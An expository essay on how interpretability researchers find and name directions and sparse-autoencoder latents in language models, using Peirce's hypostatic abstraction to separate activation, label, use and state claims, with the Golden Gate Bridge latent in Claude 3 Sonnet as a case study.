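# When a learned direction becomes a property the model "has": hypostatic abstraction and sparse-autoencoder features

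## How a direction in a network is found and given a name

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers often do this by finding regularities in the numbers a language model computes and naming them. They then write that the model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature, a truth direction or a desperation vector. Rewriting "honey is sweet" as "honey possesses sweetness" similarly turns an adjective into a thing that honey can have. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) called this step hypostatic abstraction. What the new noun refers to in a language model depends on how researchers found the thing they named.

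### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called an activation. Some activations are the outputs of neurons, the individual units inside a layer's MLP (the part of a layer that works on each token separately). Others come from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its result. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write that activations hold rich information about a model's computations but "as lists of raw numbers, they are ...".

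A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in space. Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and a token in a French sentence produced h = (2, 1, −1). A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, for instance d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The dot product of the two multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

h · d = (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0) = 2.0

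A token in an English sentence might produce (−1, 0.5, 3), whose dot product with d is −0.2. This second arrow is longer than the first, but very little of its length lies along d. If French tokens generally score high on d and English tokens generally score near zero, a researcher may call d the French direction. Each of the infinitely many other vectors in the space also gives a number for every activation. Finding a direction means picking one whose numbers correspond to something a person can describe.

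### Directions from labelled examples

The most direct way is to start with the description. A researcher collects a thousand French sentences and a thousand English ones, records the model's activations at one layer, and trains a linear probe, a classifier of the form

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until p comes out near 1 for the French activations and near 0 for the English ones. The finished w is a direction, and b sets the threshold: the probe classifies a token as French when w · h exceeds −b.

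A cruder method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations for French text and for English text, then subtracts the English average from the French one. If the averages are (3, 1, 0) for French and (1, 1, 2) for English, the difference of means is (2, 0, −2). The middle entry is zero because it is the same in both averages. The method sometimes works with only one example in each language. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the best tool was a vector computed from one pair of contrasting prompts.

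Both methods pick up any difference between the two sets of text. If the French sentences came from newspapers and the English ones from chat logs, the "French direction" is partly a newspaper direction, and the calculation won't reveal this. Even with well-matched examples, a probe establishes only a correlation, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The activation may contain enough information to tell French from English without the model's later layers using it.

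### Why researchers looked beyond neurons

A probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. Researchers who wanted an inventory of what a network represents, without drawing up the list in advance, started with its neurons. Many neurons proved polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

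The superposition hypothesis is one proposed explanation. It holds that a network represents more properties of its data than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three properties with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. When one property is present, the activation's dot product is 1 with that property's direction and −0.5 with each of the others, so a later layer that ignores negative values responds only to that property. This depends on sparsity, meaning that few properties are present at once. If all three occur together, their directions cancel and the activation is zero. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, with room for a great many directions that barely interfere with each other. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*,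 argues that the field misread the examples behind the hypothesis.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues considered a network with one neuron that must predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron fires only when the first token is correct, the average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires equally for the first two tokens, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. They concluded that forcing a language model to use few neurons at a time would not stop its neurons from being polysemantic, and they left the model unchanged and trained a second network to decompose its activations.

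### The sparse autoencoder

That second network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes in an activation h, turns it into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. With the letters simplified, the version that Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out is:

encoder: z = ReLU(E h + b)

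decoder: ĥ = D z + c

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + α (z₁ + z₂ + … )

Each entry of z is the value of one latent. To compute it, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation h with that latent's row of the matrix E and adds the latent's offset from b. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, so the latent is inactive unless h points far enough in the direction of its encoder row. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's column of D and adds the results, plus a fixed offset c, to produce the reconstruction ĥ. Researchers usually use "a latent's direction" to mean its decoder column. The encoder row, which determines when the latent is active, is a separate vector and can point in a different direction.

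The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second, the sparsity term, is α times the total latent activity. In the French token example, h = (2, 1, −1). Suppose two latents are on, one at 2.0 with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and one at 1.0 with direction (0, 0, −1). With c at zero, they rebuild (1.2, 1.6, −1). The squared error is 1.0 and, at α = 0.1, the sparsity term is 0.3, for a loss of 1.3. Adding a third latent at 1.0 with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) would reduce the error to zero and the loss to 0.4. At α = 3, the same latent would add 3 to the sparsity term while removing only 1 from the error, so training would leave it off. The researcher's choice of α therefore affects how many latents a given piece of text appears to contain. Newer variants impose sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the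 largest latents, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each one.

Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, in sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one set of 4,096 latents in detail. The loss has no term for French or any other concept. It also has no term for what the model later does with the activation, which they considered an advantage because a latent's effect on the model's output could then serve as an independent check.

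### From a latent to a label

A trained autoencoder has thousands or millions of latents, identified only by number. Naming them is a separate step, which people once did by hand and language models now mostly do.

Researchers first run a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder and collect passages on which a given latent is active. The strongest examples alone would make the latent look better than it is, so some researchers also sample weaker ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top-activating passages and five from each quarter of the latent's active range. Each passage consists of one token and up to 32 tokens before it.

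A language model then receives the passages and proposes a label. In the prompt from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), marks surround the tokens on which the latent was active, and numbers show how strongly it was active. The model must briefly describe what the examples have in common, without listing possible interpretations, and may ignore uninformative examples. These instructions make labels readable, but they probably also tend to give a latent with three unrelated triggers a single name.

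The last step is to score the label. A second language model is given only the label and predicts where the latent will be active in new text. In detection scoring, the model sorts passages into active and inactive ones, and the score is the chance that it ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one, so guessing scores 0.5. In simulation scoring, which is more demanding, the model predicts the latent's value at each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. The choice of inactive passages matters a lot. If they are random English, the label "French text" will score well even for a latent that responds only to French recipes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder inactive passages, in which the latent is off but another latent with a similar direction is on. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across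 Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 latents, of which $45 was for scoring.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored latents from two language models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Average scores held fairly steady, with mean detection on the smaller model staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when the researchers drew a different random sample of passages from the same collection, the ten best-scoring latents overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less, on both detection and simulation. Some variation between collections is legitimate, since a latent may be specific to computer code, but that can't explain variation between random samples from the same collection. An average score is therefore decent evidence about a batch of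 labels, but a high score from a single sample is weak evidence that a particular label fits its latent.

### Steering and ablation

The methods so far only observe the model. To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers change the activation partway through the computation and see how the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. For example, adding 5 times the French direction changes the activation (2, 1, −1) to (5, 5, −1), which the later layers then use. With an autoencoder, researchers can instead set a latent to a chosen value, as Anthropic did with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

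Ablation instead removes the direction. Subtracting (h · d) d from h leaves (0.8, −0.6, −1), whose dot product with d is zero. To ablate a latent, Gerasimov and colleagues set it to zero, replaced the original activation with the autoencoder's altered reconstruction, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Neurons can be ablated too. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in a large open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

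Steering and ablation experiments are better evidence of causation than a probe's accuracy, but their results can be hard to interpret. A large steering multiple can push an activation to values it never takes on ordinary text, so the resulting change in output may not reflect what the direction normally does. A null result from ablation is also ambiguous, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the missing piece. Google DeepMind lists this effect among the obstacles to clean causal results.

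### Sparse autoencoders in late 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders but expect less of them than they did in 2023. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them and then cut back. The team had predicted that classifiers built on latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. It still rates autoencoders highly for finding things nobody thought to look for, but advises building a labelled dataset when the target is already known. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a "valuable tool" in safety work. Anthropic's researchers look for active latents in transcripts of worrying behaviour and then use those latents as probes on other transcripts, but a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability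 team priorities update* that the Anthropic team had moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models into components and towards present-day safety uses.

Neurons are again an alternative to autoencoder latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder latents. But in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) write that most current tools still use learned latents, directions, or separate models that describe activations in words.

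### Four meanings of "feature"

Researchers usually call the things these methods find features, but they use the word for at least four different things. All four occur in *Towards Monosemanticity*. When Bricken and colleagues state the superposition hypothesis, they use "features" to mean properties of the data, such as a sentence being in French. A few paragraphs later, they use it for interpretable directions in activation space: "We call these directions features". The 4,096 features they examine most closely are latents from one training run. They also set out to show that several of these are "functionally specific causal units", where a feature is a working part of the model.

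"The French feature" could mean a property of the text, a latent in the autoencoder, a direction in activation space, or a working part of the language model. A sentence is in French whether or not a network ever processes it. The latent belongs to the autoencoder, and deleting the autoencoder doesn't change how the language model runs. The direction, like every other direction, exists in activation space whatever the model does. Only the working part depends on how the model itself computes, and it takes experiments on the model to show that there is one. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish "latent" from "feature", which removes one source of confusion, but "feature" can still mean any of the other three.

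Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They don't choose between the two, but they found similar latents in different models and take this as a hint that features "have some existence beyond individual models".

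## Peirce's hypostatic abstraction and the four statements a named direction can make

Bricken and colleagues asked whether features are parts of a model or only a convenient description of it. The answer depends partly on what kind of noun "feature" is. Some abstract nouns are shorthand for facts people already know, while others are guesses about a cause nobody has found yet. The two kinds look alike in a sentence, and Peirce used one of each, sweetness and opium's "dormitive virtue", to illustrate hypostatic abstraction.

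### Honey and sweetness

Peirce defined hypostatic abstraction in "The Simplest Mathematics" (1902; *Collected Papers* 4.235). A mailing-list post, *RE* (Whitson, 2005), reproduces the passage in full. In the passage, Peirce complained that nearly all modern books on logic made one of two mistakes. Some treated abstract nouns as a matter of grammar that logicians could ignore. Others confused making an abstract noun with prescission, his term for attending to one feature of a thing and disregarding the rest.

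Even the most ordinary perception involves prescission. A person who notices that it is light, and pays no attention to the furniture, has separated the light from everything else in view. Hypostatic abstraction is the further step from "it is light" to "there is light here," which introduces light as a thing.

With honey, the starting point is a judgment about a single subject, "honey is sweet". The thinker then treats the same fact as a relation between honey and a second subject, so that the sentence becomes "honey possesses sweetness". *Hypostatic Abstraction*, an article on the blog *Inquiry Into Inquiry*, describes this as a change in the number of subjects that the predicate takes, with no change in the information:

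Sweet(honey) → Possesses(honey, sweetness)

"Is sweet" needs one subject and "possesses" needs two. The article calls the new subject, sweetness, a hypostatic object. Peirce allowed it only one kind of existence, which consists in the truth of sentences that have "sweet" as their predicate. For any x,

x possesses sweetness if and only if x is sweet.

The step can therefore be reversed. Anyone who hears that honey possesses sweetness can turn this back into "honey is sweet" and check it by tasting the honey.

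Peirce concluded that "there is, after all, no fiction" in talking about sweetness, though he admitted that sweetness is in one sense a fictitious thing. A fiction involves some pretence, and people who talk about sweetness don't pretend that it exists in any way beyond some things being sweet. They claim only to be considering the fact that honey is sweet in the form of a relation, which people really can do.

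### Why the step is safe in mathematics

Peirce valued hypostatic abstraction for what it lets people do next. He thought sweetness was one of the least useful examples, since it does little more than help someone remark that the sweetness of honey is cloying. Mathematics has better examples, such as treating a dozen as a single thing, which lets people count dozens. Similarly, a geometer who has said that a moving point "describes a line" can then move the line to generate a surface. In a 1902 grant application, Peirce wrote that thought makes no considerable advance without introducing something the premises did not contain, as Euclid does when he adds a line to a diagram.

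Short (2007), in *Peirce’s Theory of Signs*, quotes that application and gives a small modern example of the same operation. Suppose that everything red is round. Then the set of red things is a subset of the set of round things:

if Red(x) → Round(x) for every x, then {x : Red(x)} ⊆ {x : Round(x)}

The premise is only about individual things. The conclusion is about two sets, and a set has properties that its members lack, such as a number of members. Even so, if the premise is true, the conclusion must be true. Short attributes this to the kind of thing the inference introduces. A set of red things consists in facts about which things are red, so once those facts are in place, nothing else could make the conclusion false. A thing whose being consists only in the facts that define it can be called a "defined object".

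Physics has many defined objects too. A body's centre of gravity is a geometrical abstraction, and the voltage across part of a circuit consists in a difference of electrical potential. Short warns against concluding that such things are unreal, since voltages exist at particular places and times and explain a range of effects. But a voltage is nothing more than certain facts about the circuit.

### Opium and the guess at a cause

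In a scene by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree must explain why opium puts people to sleep. He answers, to applause, that it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to cause sleep. The joke is that he has only restated the question using a noun. Peirce said in a lecture, quoted in *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009), that he had thought the change purely verbal until he found the same "despised juggle" in almost every helpful step in mathematics. He granted that the candidate's answer explains nothing, but called it "good sound doctrine" that something in opium must account for the facts. He also wrote in paragraph 5.534 of the *Collected Papers* that the answer attributes sleep to "some peculiarity in the opium". Legg (1999), in *Extension, intension and dormitive virtue*, takes Peirce to hold that this kind of abstraction is a crucial and mostly unnoticed step in much working inference.

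Short points out, however, that the opium example differs from the mathematical cases in two respects. First, the inference isn't a necessary one. Everyone who took opium might have fallen asleep by coincidence, but the candidate's answer rules that out and places the cause in the opium rather than, say, in the bed rest the doctor prescribed with it. Second, the dormitive virtue can't consist in people falling asleep, because it is supposed to explain why they do. It has to be some constituent or power of the opium. A noun of this kind refers to an unknown, posited cause that people can describe only by its supposed effect.

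"Opium has a dormitive virtue" can mean only that people who take opium tend to fall asleep. The virtue is then a defined object, and the statement adds nothing to the observations. But a speaker can use the same words to mean that something in the opium makes people fall asleep, which is a further hypothesis.

Short's plainest example of a posited cause is a murderer. John is lying on the floor as though he had died violently, and someone asks, "Who is the murderer?" The questioner assumes that John is dead, that a person killed him, and that only one person did. If he fell, or if two people attacked him, "the murderer" refers to nobody, so a posited cause can fail either because there is no such thing or because there is more than one. If John turns out to be alive, Susan might still murder him next week, but she wouldn't be the murderer the questioner had in mind. That murderer was a fiction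 the questioner introduced by mistake, not a possible person who happened not to exist.

Heat and temperature are more successful examples. Before anyone knew what temperature was, people could define it as whatever a thermometer measures, and for all they knew it was a kind of substance. It turned out to be an average of the random kinetic energy of molecules. An average is itself a defined object, so here a defined object replaced a posited cause. The everyday word "heat" covered two quantities, heat and temperature, which theorists had to separate before they could explain either. A large cold lake, for example, contains more heat than a small cup of hot water but has a lower temperature.

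Those theorists still disagreed about whether heat was a weightless fluid called caloric or a motion of small parts. Count Rumford then observed that boring out a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued, which the fluid theory did not predict. Supporters of that theory couldn't dismiss the observation as begging the question, because "heat" here meant only whatever boils water. Short concludes that such vague nouns are valuable as well as safe. Someone can be right that opium has a dormitive virtue but wrong that the virtue is an alkaloid, or right that it is an alkaloid but wrong that its formula is C₁₇H₁₉NO₃. But if an alkaloid in opium causes sleep, then opium must have a dormitive virtue.

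### Resistance, habit strength and libido

The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed much the same distinction in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* (1948), after noticing that their colleagues used the two terms interchangeably. An intervening variable only summarises relations among measured quantities. Their example is electrical resistance. If 6 volts across a wire produce a current of 2 amperes, the wire's resistance is 3 ohms, and saying so means only that voltage and current are related in this way. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, is supposed to be an entity or process that exists in addition to the measurements.

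Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs differ in their logical relation to the evidence. Statements about an intervening variable are true if and only if the observed law is true. Statements about a hypothetical construct also require the law to be true, but they can be false even when it is. For example, a physicist who assumes that a gas consists of small particles obeying the laws of mechanics can derive, with some simplifying assumptions, the law that the gas's pressure times its volume is constant. The physicist can't derive claims about particles from that law alone, because it contains nothing about them.

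MacCorquodale and Meehl's main case was "habit strength", a quantity in the learning theory of the psychologist Clark Hull. Hull wrote it as a product of functions of four things that an experimenter controls: the number of rewards, their size, their delay, and the timing of the stimulus relative to the response. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that multiplying the same terms in different combinations gives 15 alternative sets of intervening variables, all of which fit the data equally well. Asking whether habit strength "really exists" then only means asking whether the equation is correct. But if Hull also meant a state of the animal's nervous system, the term had what they called "surplus meaning", and the claim that this state exists could be false even if the equation fitted every experiment.

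Problems arise when a term acquires surplus meaning without anyone saying so. MacCorquodale and Meehl give the example of libido. A writer might introduce it as a general term for basic strivings, which is harmless, but a few chapters later the libido is flowing, being dammed up, and turning into anxiety. The summary term has become what they call "a 'something' which has a host of causal properties". They objected that the writer never stated these new properties as hypotheses, and that the nervous system contains no pipes through which anything of the kind could flow. They did not object to libido being unobservable, since that objection would also rule out much of physics.

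When people call reification a fallacy, they usually mean the error of crediting a noun's object with causal powers that the facts behind it don't support. Critics have also brought this charge against *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from intelligence tests. Making the noun is not itself an error, and the word "reification" has a neutral use too. *Hypostatic Abstraction* lists it as another name for Peirce's operation.

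### A latent as a defined object

None of these writers had neural networks in mind, so carrying their distinctions over to a latent takes an argument. Write w for a latent's encoder row, b for its offset and h for the activation that an input x produces. Anyone can give a name, such as f-ness, to the condition for the latent to be active, and apply Peirce's step:

x has f-ness if and only if w · h + b > 0.

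This f-ness is defined as the result of the calculation and nothing more, so we can be sure it exists if we are sure of the arithmetic. But many other things exist in the same sense. For example, we can compare w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) with an arbitrary direction of the same length, r = (0.36, −0.48, 0.8), on four tokens, two from French sentences and two from English ones. Both directions have an offset of −1.

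| Token | Activation h | w · h − 1 | r · h − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (2, 1, −1) | 1.00 | −1.56 |
| French | (1, 1.5, 2.5) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| English | (−1, 0.5, 3) | −1.20 | 0.80 |
| English | (1, −1, −1) | −1.20 | −0.96 |

The first direction gives positive values for both French tokens and neither English token, while the arbitrary direction gives positive values for one French token and one English token. R-ness is as well defined as f-ness, even though a person would naturally prefer the first direction. The statement "the second French token has r-ness" is just as true as "the second French token has f-ness".

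There is a direction for every way of dividing these tokens. Four points can be split into two groups in 16 ways, counting those that put all four on one side. If the points are in three dimensions and don't all lie in one plane, some direction and threshold will produce each split. The same holds for n + 1 points in general position in n dimensions. A researcher who sorts 1,000 passages into two piles by tossing a coin can therefore expect to find a direction that separates the piles perfectly in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. That direction won't predict the coin toss for the next passage, so researchers test a probe on examples that they kept out of its training.

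The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, described the same abundance in general terms. He used "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous or hard to describe. In this sense any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or have little in common. "Almost all properties are causally irrelevant", he wrote, and nothing about the abundant properties as such makes the relevant ones stand out. Lewis therefore set apart a small minority of natural properties, which make the things that share them resemble each other and which matter to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, so being metallic might be fairly natural without being perfectly natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics* lists causation, the laws of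 nature and the content of thought among the subjects for which Lewis found the abundant properties inadequate.

Both f-ness and r-ness are properties in the abundant sense. What a researcher wants to know is whether f-ness is appreciably more natural, and the way autoencoders learn gives some reason to hope so. Training searches for directions that rebuild the activations with few active latents, while r went through no such search. But economical rebuilding is a fact about a collection of activations, and it can leave a choice open, much as Hull's equation did. The activation (2, 1, −1) is

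2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, −1)

and it is also

2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, −1).

Both sums rebuild it exactly, and in both the latents' values add up to 4, so they give the same loss on this token. On other tokens, one set of directions may give a lower loss than the other. Experiments on untrained networks and on repeated training runs are needed to determine how far trained latents pass tests of existence and uniqueness.

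The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a sceptical position on which calling one property more natural than another merely projects human concerns onto the world. For networks, this doubt applies more strongly to a direction's label than to its causal role. Whether later layers respond more strongly to a change along w than to an equal change along r depends on the model's weights, and the answer would be the same if nobody cared about French. Calling w "the French direction", however, relies on a category that people brought to the model.

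### How the subject changes from the text to the model

Peirce's step keeps its subject. The first sentence is about honey and so is the second. Interpretability researchers often make a step that looks similar:

This text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

The premise here is about a text, but the conclusion is about a model. Applied properly, Peirce's operation would give "this text possesses Golden-Gate-Bridge-aboutness", which is true but is still a statement about the text. No number of texts about the bridge would support a conclusion about the model without a premise about what the model does when it processes them.

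Reversing hypostatic abstraction turns "honey possesses sweetness" back into "honey is sweet". "The model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" should likewise turn back into a plain sentence about the model, but the only candidates of the same form are sentences like "the model is the Golden Gate Bridge", which no researcher means. So the noun phrase "Golden Gate Bridge feature" must have come from somewhere else.

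Psychological labels make the change harder to spot because the reversed sentence makes sense. Suppose a researcher finds a "desperation vector" by averaging activations over stories about desperate people. The plain sentences behind that noun have the form "this character is desperate", so they describe the characters. The vector can indicate a character's desperation without the model being desperate, but a reader could well turn "the model has a desperation vector" back into "the model is desperate" and believe it.

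A researcher who uses a noun to name a direction needs to support it with a plain statement about what happens in the model. The weakest statement is that one text produced an activation above a threshold. Two stronger ones are that a certain kind of text does this and that the model uses the activation. The strongest is that the model itself is in the state the label describes.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

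These possibilities give four claims. "Y" stands for whatever the label is, such as "in French" or "about the bridge".

| Claim | General form | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation claim | This input drives this latent, or this projection, above its threshold. | A repeat of the calculation gives a value below the threshold. |
| Label claim | This latent or direction is active on inputs that are Y, and only on those. | It is inactive on some inputs that are Y, or active on some that are not. |
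| Use claim | The model represents Y here, and its later computation uses that. | Changing the direction within its normal range leaves everything to do with Y as it was, and no other part of the model is compensating. |
| State claim | The model itself is Y, believes Y or feels Y. | The model lacks whatever being Y, believing Y or feeling Y would involve. |

Checking an activation claim takes one run of the model and a line of arithmetic. Like a statement about a wire's resistance, the claim introduces only a defined object, and the evidence for it can be as strong as any evidence. But it covers only one token, at one layer, with one autoencoder or probe, and it includes nothing about French or bridges.

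A label claim is a generalisation, and researchers have to check both that the latent is active on passages about the labelled subject and that the passages that activate it are about that subject. Suppose a collection contains a million passages, of which 100 are about the bridge, and a latent is active on 90 of those 100 and on one in a thousand of the rest, or about 1,000 other passages. Only about 8% of the passages that activate the latent are then about the bridge. A test with 100 bridge passages and 100 others would probably miss this, since the latent would most likely be inactive on all of the others. The evidence for a label claim therefore has to include text in roughly the proportions found in the model's input, or a correction for the difference.

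It also has to include near misses, like the harder inactive passages used in label scoring. For a bridge latent, those might be passages about Alcatraz and the Brooklyn Bridge. Very few latents are likely to satisfy "only on those" without exception. For the rest, an accurate report gives two rates: the share of Y passages on which the latent activates, and the share of the passages activating it that are about Y. A label claim doesn't posit a cause, and it goes beyond the passages somebody has checked only in the way any observed regularity does.

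A use claim does posit a cause, and a label claim can't establish it however well it is supported. Suppose that the only later computation of any importance takes the dot product of the activation with u = (0.8, −0.6, 0). Then

u · w = (0.8 × 0.6) + (−0.6 × 0.8) + 0 = 0

and adding any multiple of w to the activation leaves u · h exactly where it was. The direction w would go on separating the French tokens from the English ones in the earlier table, and a probe built from it would make no mistakes on them. The model would still make no use of it. If u were equal to w, adding 5w would raise the dot product by 5. The activations are the same in both cases, so no amount of reading them can tell the cases apart.

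Evidence for use therefore comes mostly from steering and ablation, with changes small enough to stay within the range that ordinary text produces. The effects on the output should relate to Y. The experiment also needs a control, such as adding an arbitrary direction of the same length. If that changes the output just as much and in the same way, the effect is not specific to w.

Like "the murderer", "the model's French feature" presupposes that there is such a thing and that there is only one. MacCorquodale and Meehl's discussion of electric current suggests how to test the second presupposition. A physicist can measure a current by how much silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle. The agreement between these procedures is an empirical discovery and doesn't follow from the definition of either. For a latent, the procedures are checking which text activates it, steering with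 it and ablating it. If all three point to French across many inputs, that is good evidence that a single thing explains the results. If the latent is active on French text but steering with it produces formal English, "the French feature" covers more than one thing, as "heat" once did.

A state claim needs an account of what it would be for a model to be Y, which no experiment on directions supplies. A model can better predict the next line of a story if it represents the fear of the character who is about to speak and uses that representation. A model that does this satisfies the use claim for fear, but that doesn't show that the model is afraid, because the fear it represents is the character's. To support the state claim, a researcher would have to find effects of the direction in settings where nobody in the text is afraid, and show that those effects match what fear in the model itself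 would produce. The requirements for belief are perhaps easier to state, for instance that the model relies on the supposed belief across many different tasks, but there is no agreed list of requirements for feeling.

Peirce's step would let us infer "the model has desperation" from "the model is desperate" without further evidence. But we would first have to establish that the model is desperate, and finding a vector named "desperation" doesn't show that.

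The four claims do not build on one another. If a latent misses half of all French text but contributes to the computation whenever it is active, the use claim is true on those inputs and the label claim is false. A state claim could be true of a model in which no single direction corresponds to the state, so failing to find a vector would not refute it.

### The objection that science needs posited causes

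One objection to this caution is that it would have stopped chemists from looking for morphine. Peirce defended the dormitive virtue because it directs attention to something in the opium, and Short adds that nobody can search for a cause without first supposing that there is one. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought Hull's best hypotheses would be hard to defend as convenient summaries of what rats do, and suspected that he had proposed them because he thought they might be true. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a consistent reading of the standard models in psychological testing requires their latent variables (unobserved traits such as an ability) to be real. Interpretability researchers who made only activation and label claims could catalogue regularities but not explain them.

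The complaint is correct, but it applies to a rule that nobody needs to adopt. Use claims and state claims are legitimate hypotheses. The argument is against the move that MacCorquodale and Meehl found in talk of libido. A researcher introduces a latent as "active on passages in which a character lies", calls it "the deception feature" in the next paragraph, and by the discussion section writes that the model's deception feature switches on because the model intends to deceive. Each description makes a stronger claim than the one before, without any new evidence.

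Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden also give a reason for care that applies even if latent variables are real. They hold that the relation between a trait and test scores can be causal, but that when a model describes differences between people, the causal relation doesn't apply to the individual person. A factor might explain why Ann scores higher than Ben without being a process in Ann. Similarly, a direction might explain differences among a million texts well without corresponding to any step in how the language model processes one of them. Showing that the direction corresponds to such a step requires experiments on single runs of the model.

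Networks differ from opium, and from the rats of 1948, in that researchers can read and alter every number in them, so there is no undiscovered substance left to find. Positing a cause in a network means guessing which of those numbers do a certain job. When a model continues French text in French and English text in English, something in its computation must account for the difference. That claim is about as safe as saying that opium has a dormitive virtue. Claiming that a particular direction accounts for the difference is riskier, more like proposing a chemical formula. The true account might involve that direction, several directions, or a set of neurons that no single vector summarises.

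Few papers use a phrase as noncommittal as "whatever in the model accounts for its continuing in French". Short observes that scientists tend to be impatient with such placeholders and prefer to say directly what a thing is, which is partly why each side in the dispute over heat defined it in its own theory's terms. The placeholder would still be useful, because researchers who study neurons and those who study latents could use it to identify the behaviour they both want to explain, then compare how much of it disappears when they ablate the neurons and when they ablate the latents.

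## The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known sparse-autoencoder latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found it after training autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic then offered to the public (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). Anthropic's earlier study had used a one-layer language model, and a major worry at the time was that the method would not scale to commercial models.

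### Three autoencoders and their dead latents

The researchers recorded activations from the residual stream halfway through the model and trained three autoencoders of different sizes on them. They counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the autoencoder | Share dead | Latents left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
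| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead latent is as well defined as any other, but no text in the sample met its condition. Some dead latents may just activate rarely. One that activates on average once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of looking dead in a sample of this size.

On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active in each autoencoder, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The autoencoders therefore left up to 35% of that layer's variance unexplained.

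### What activates the bridge latent

The bridge latent is number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder. Essentially all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

Templeton and colleagues had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the label fit about 1,000 of the latent's activations, on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 means that the label is irrelevant to the whole passage, and a 3 means that it cleanly identifies the text on which the latent is active (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*). The strong activations all fitted the label well, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues don't choose between several possible explanations for the decline. The model might use weak activations for low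 confidence or for related ideas, the autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong.

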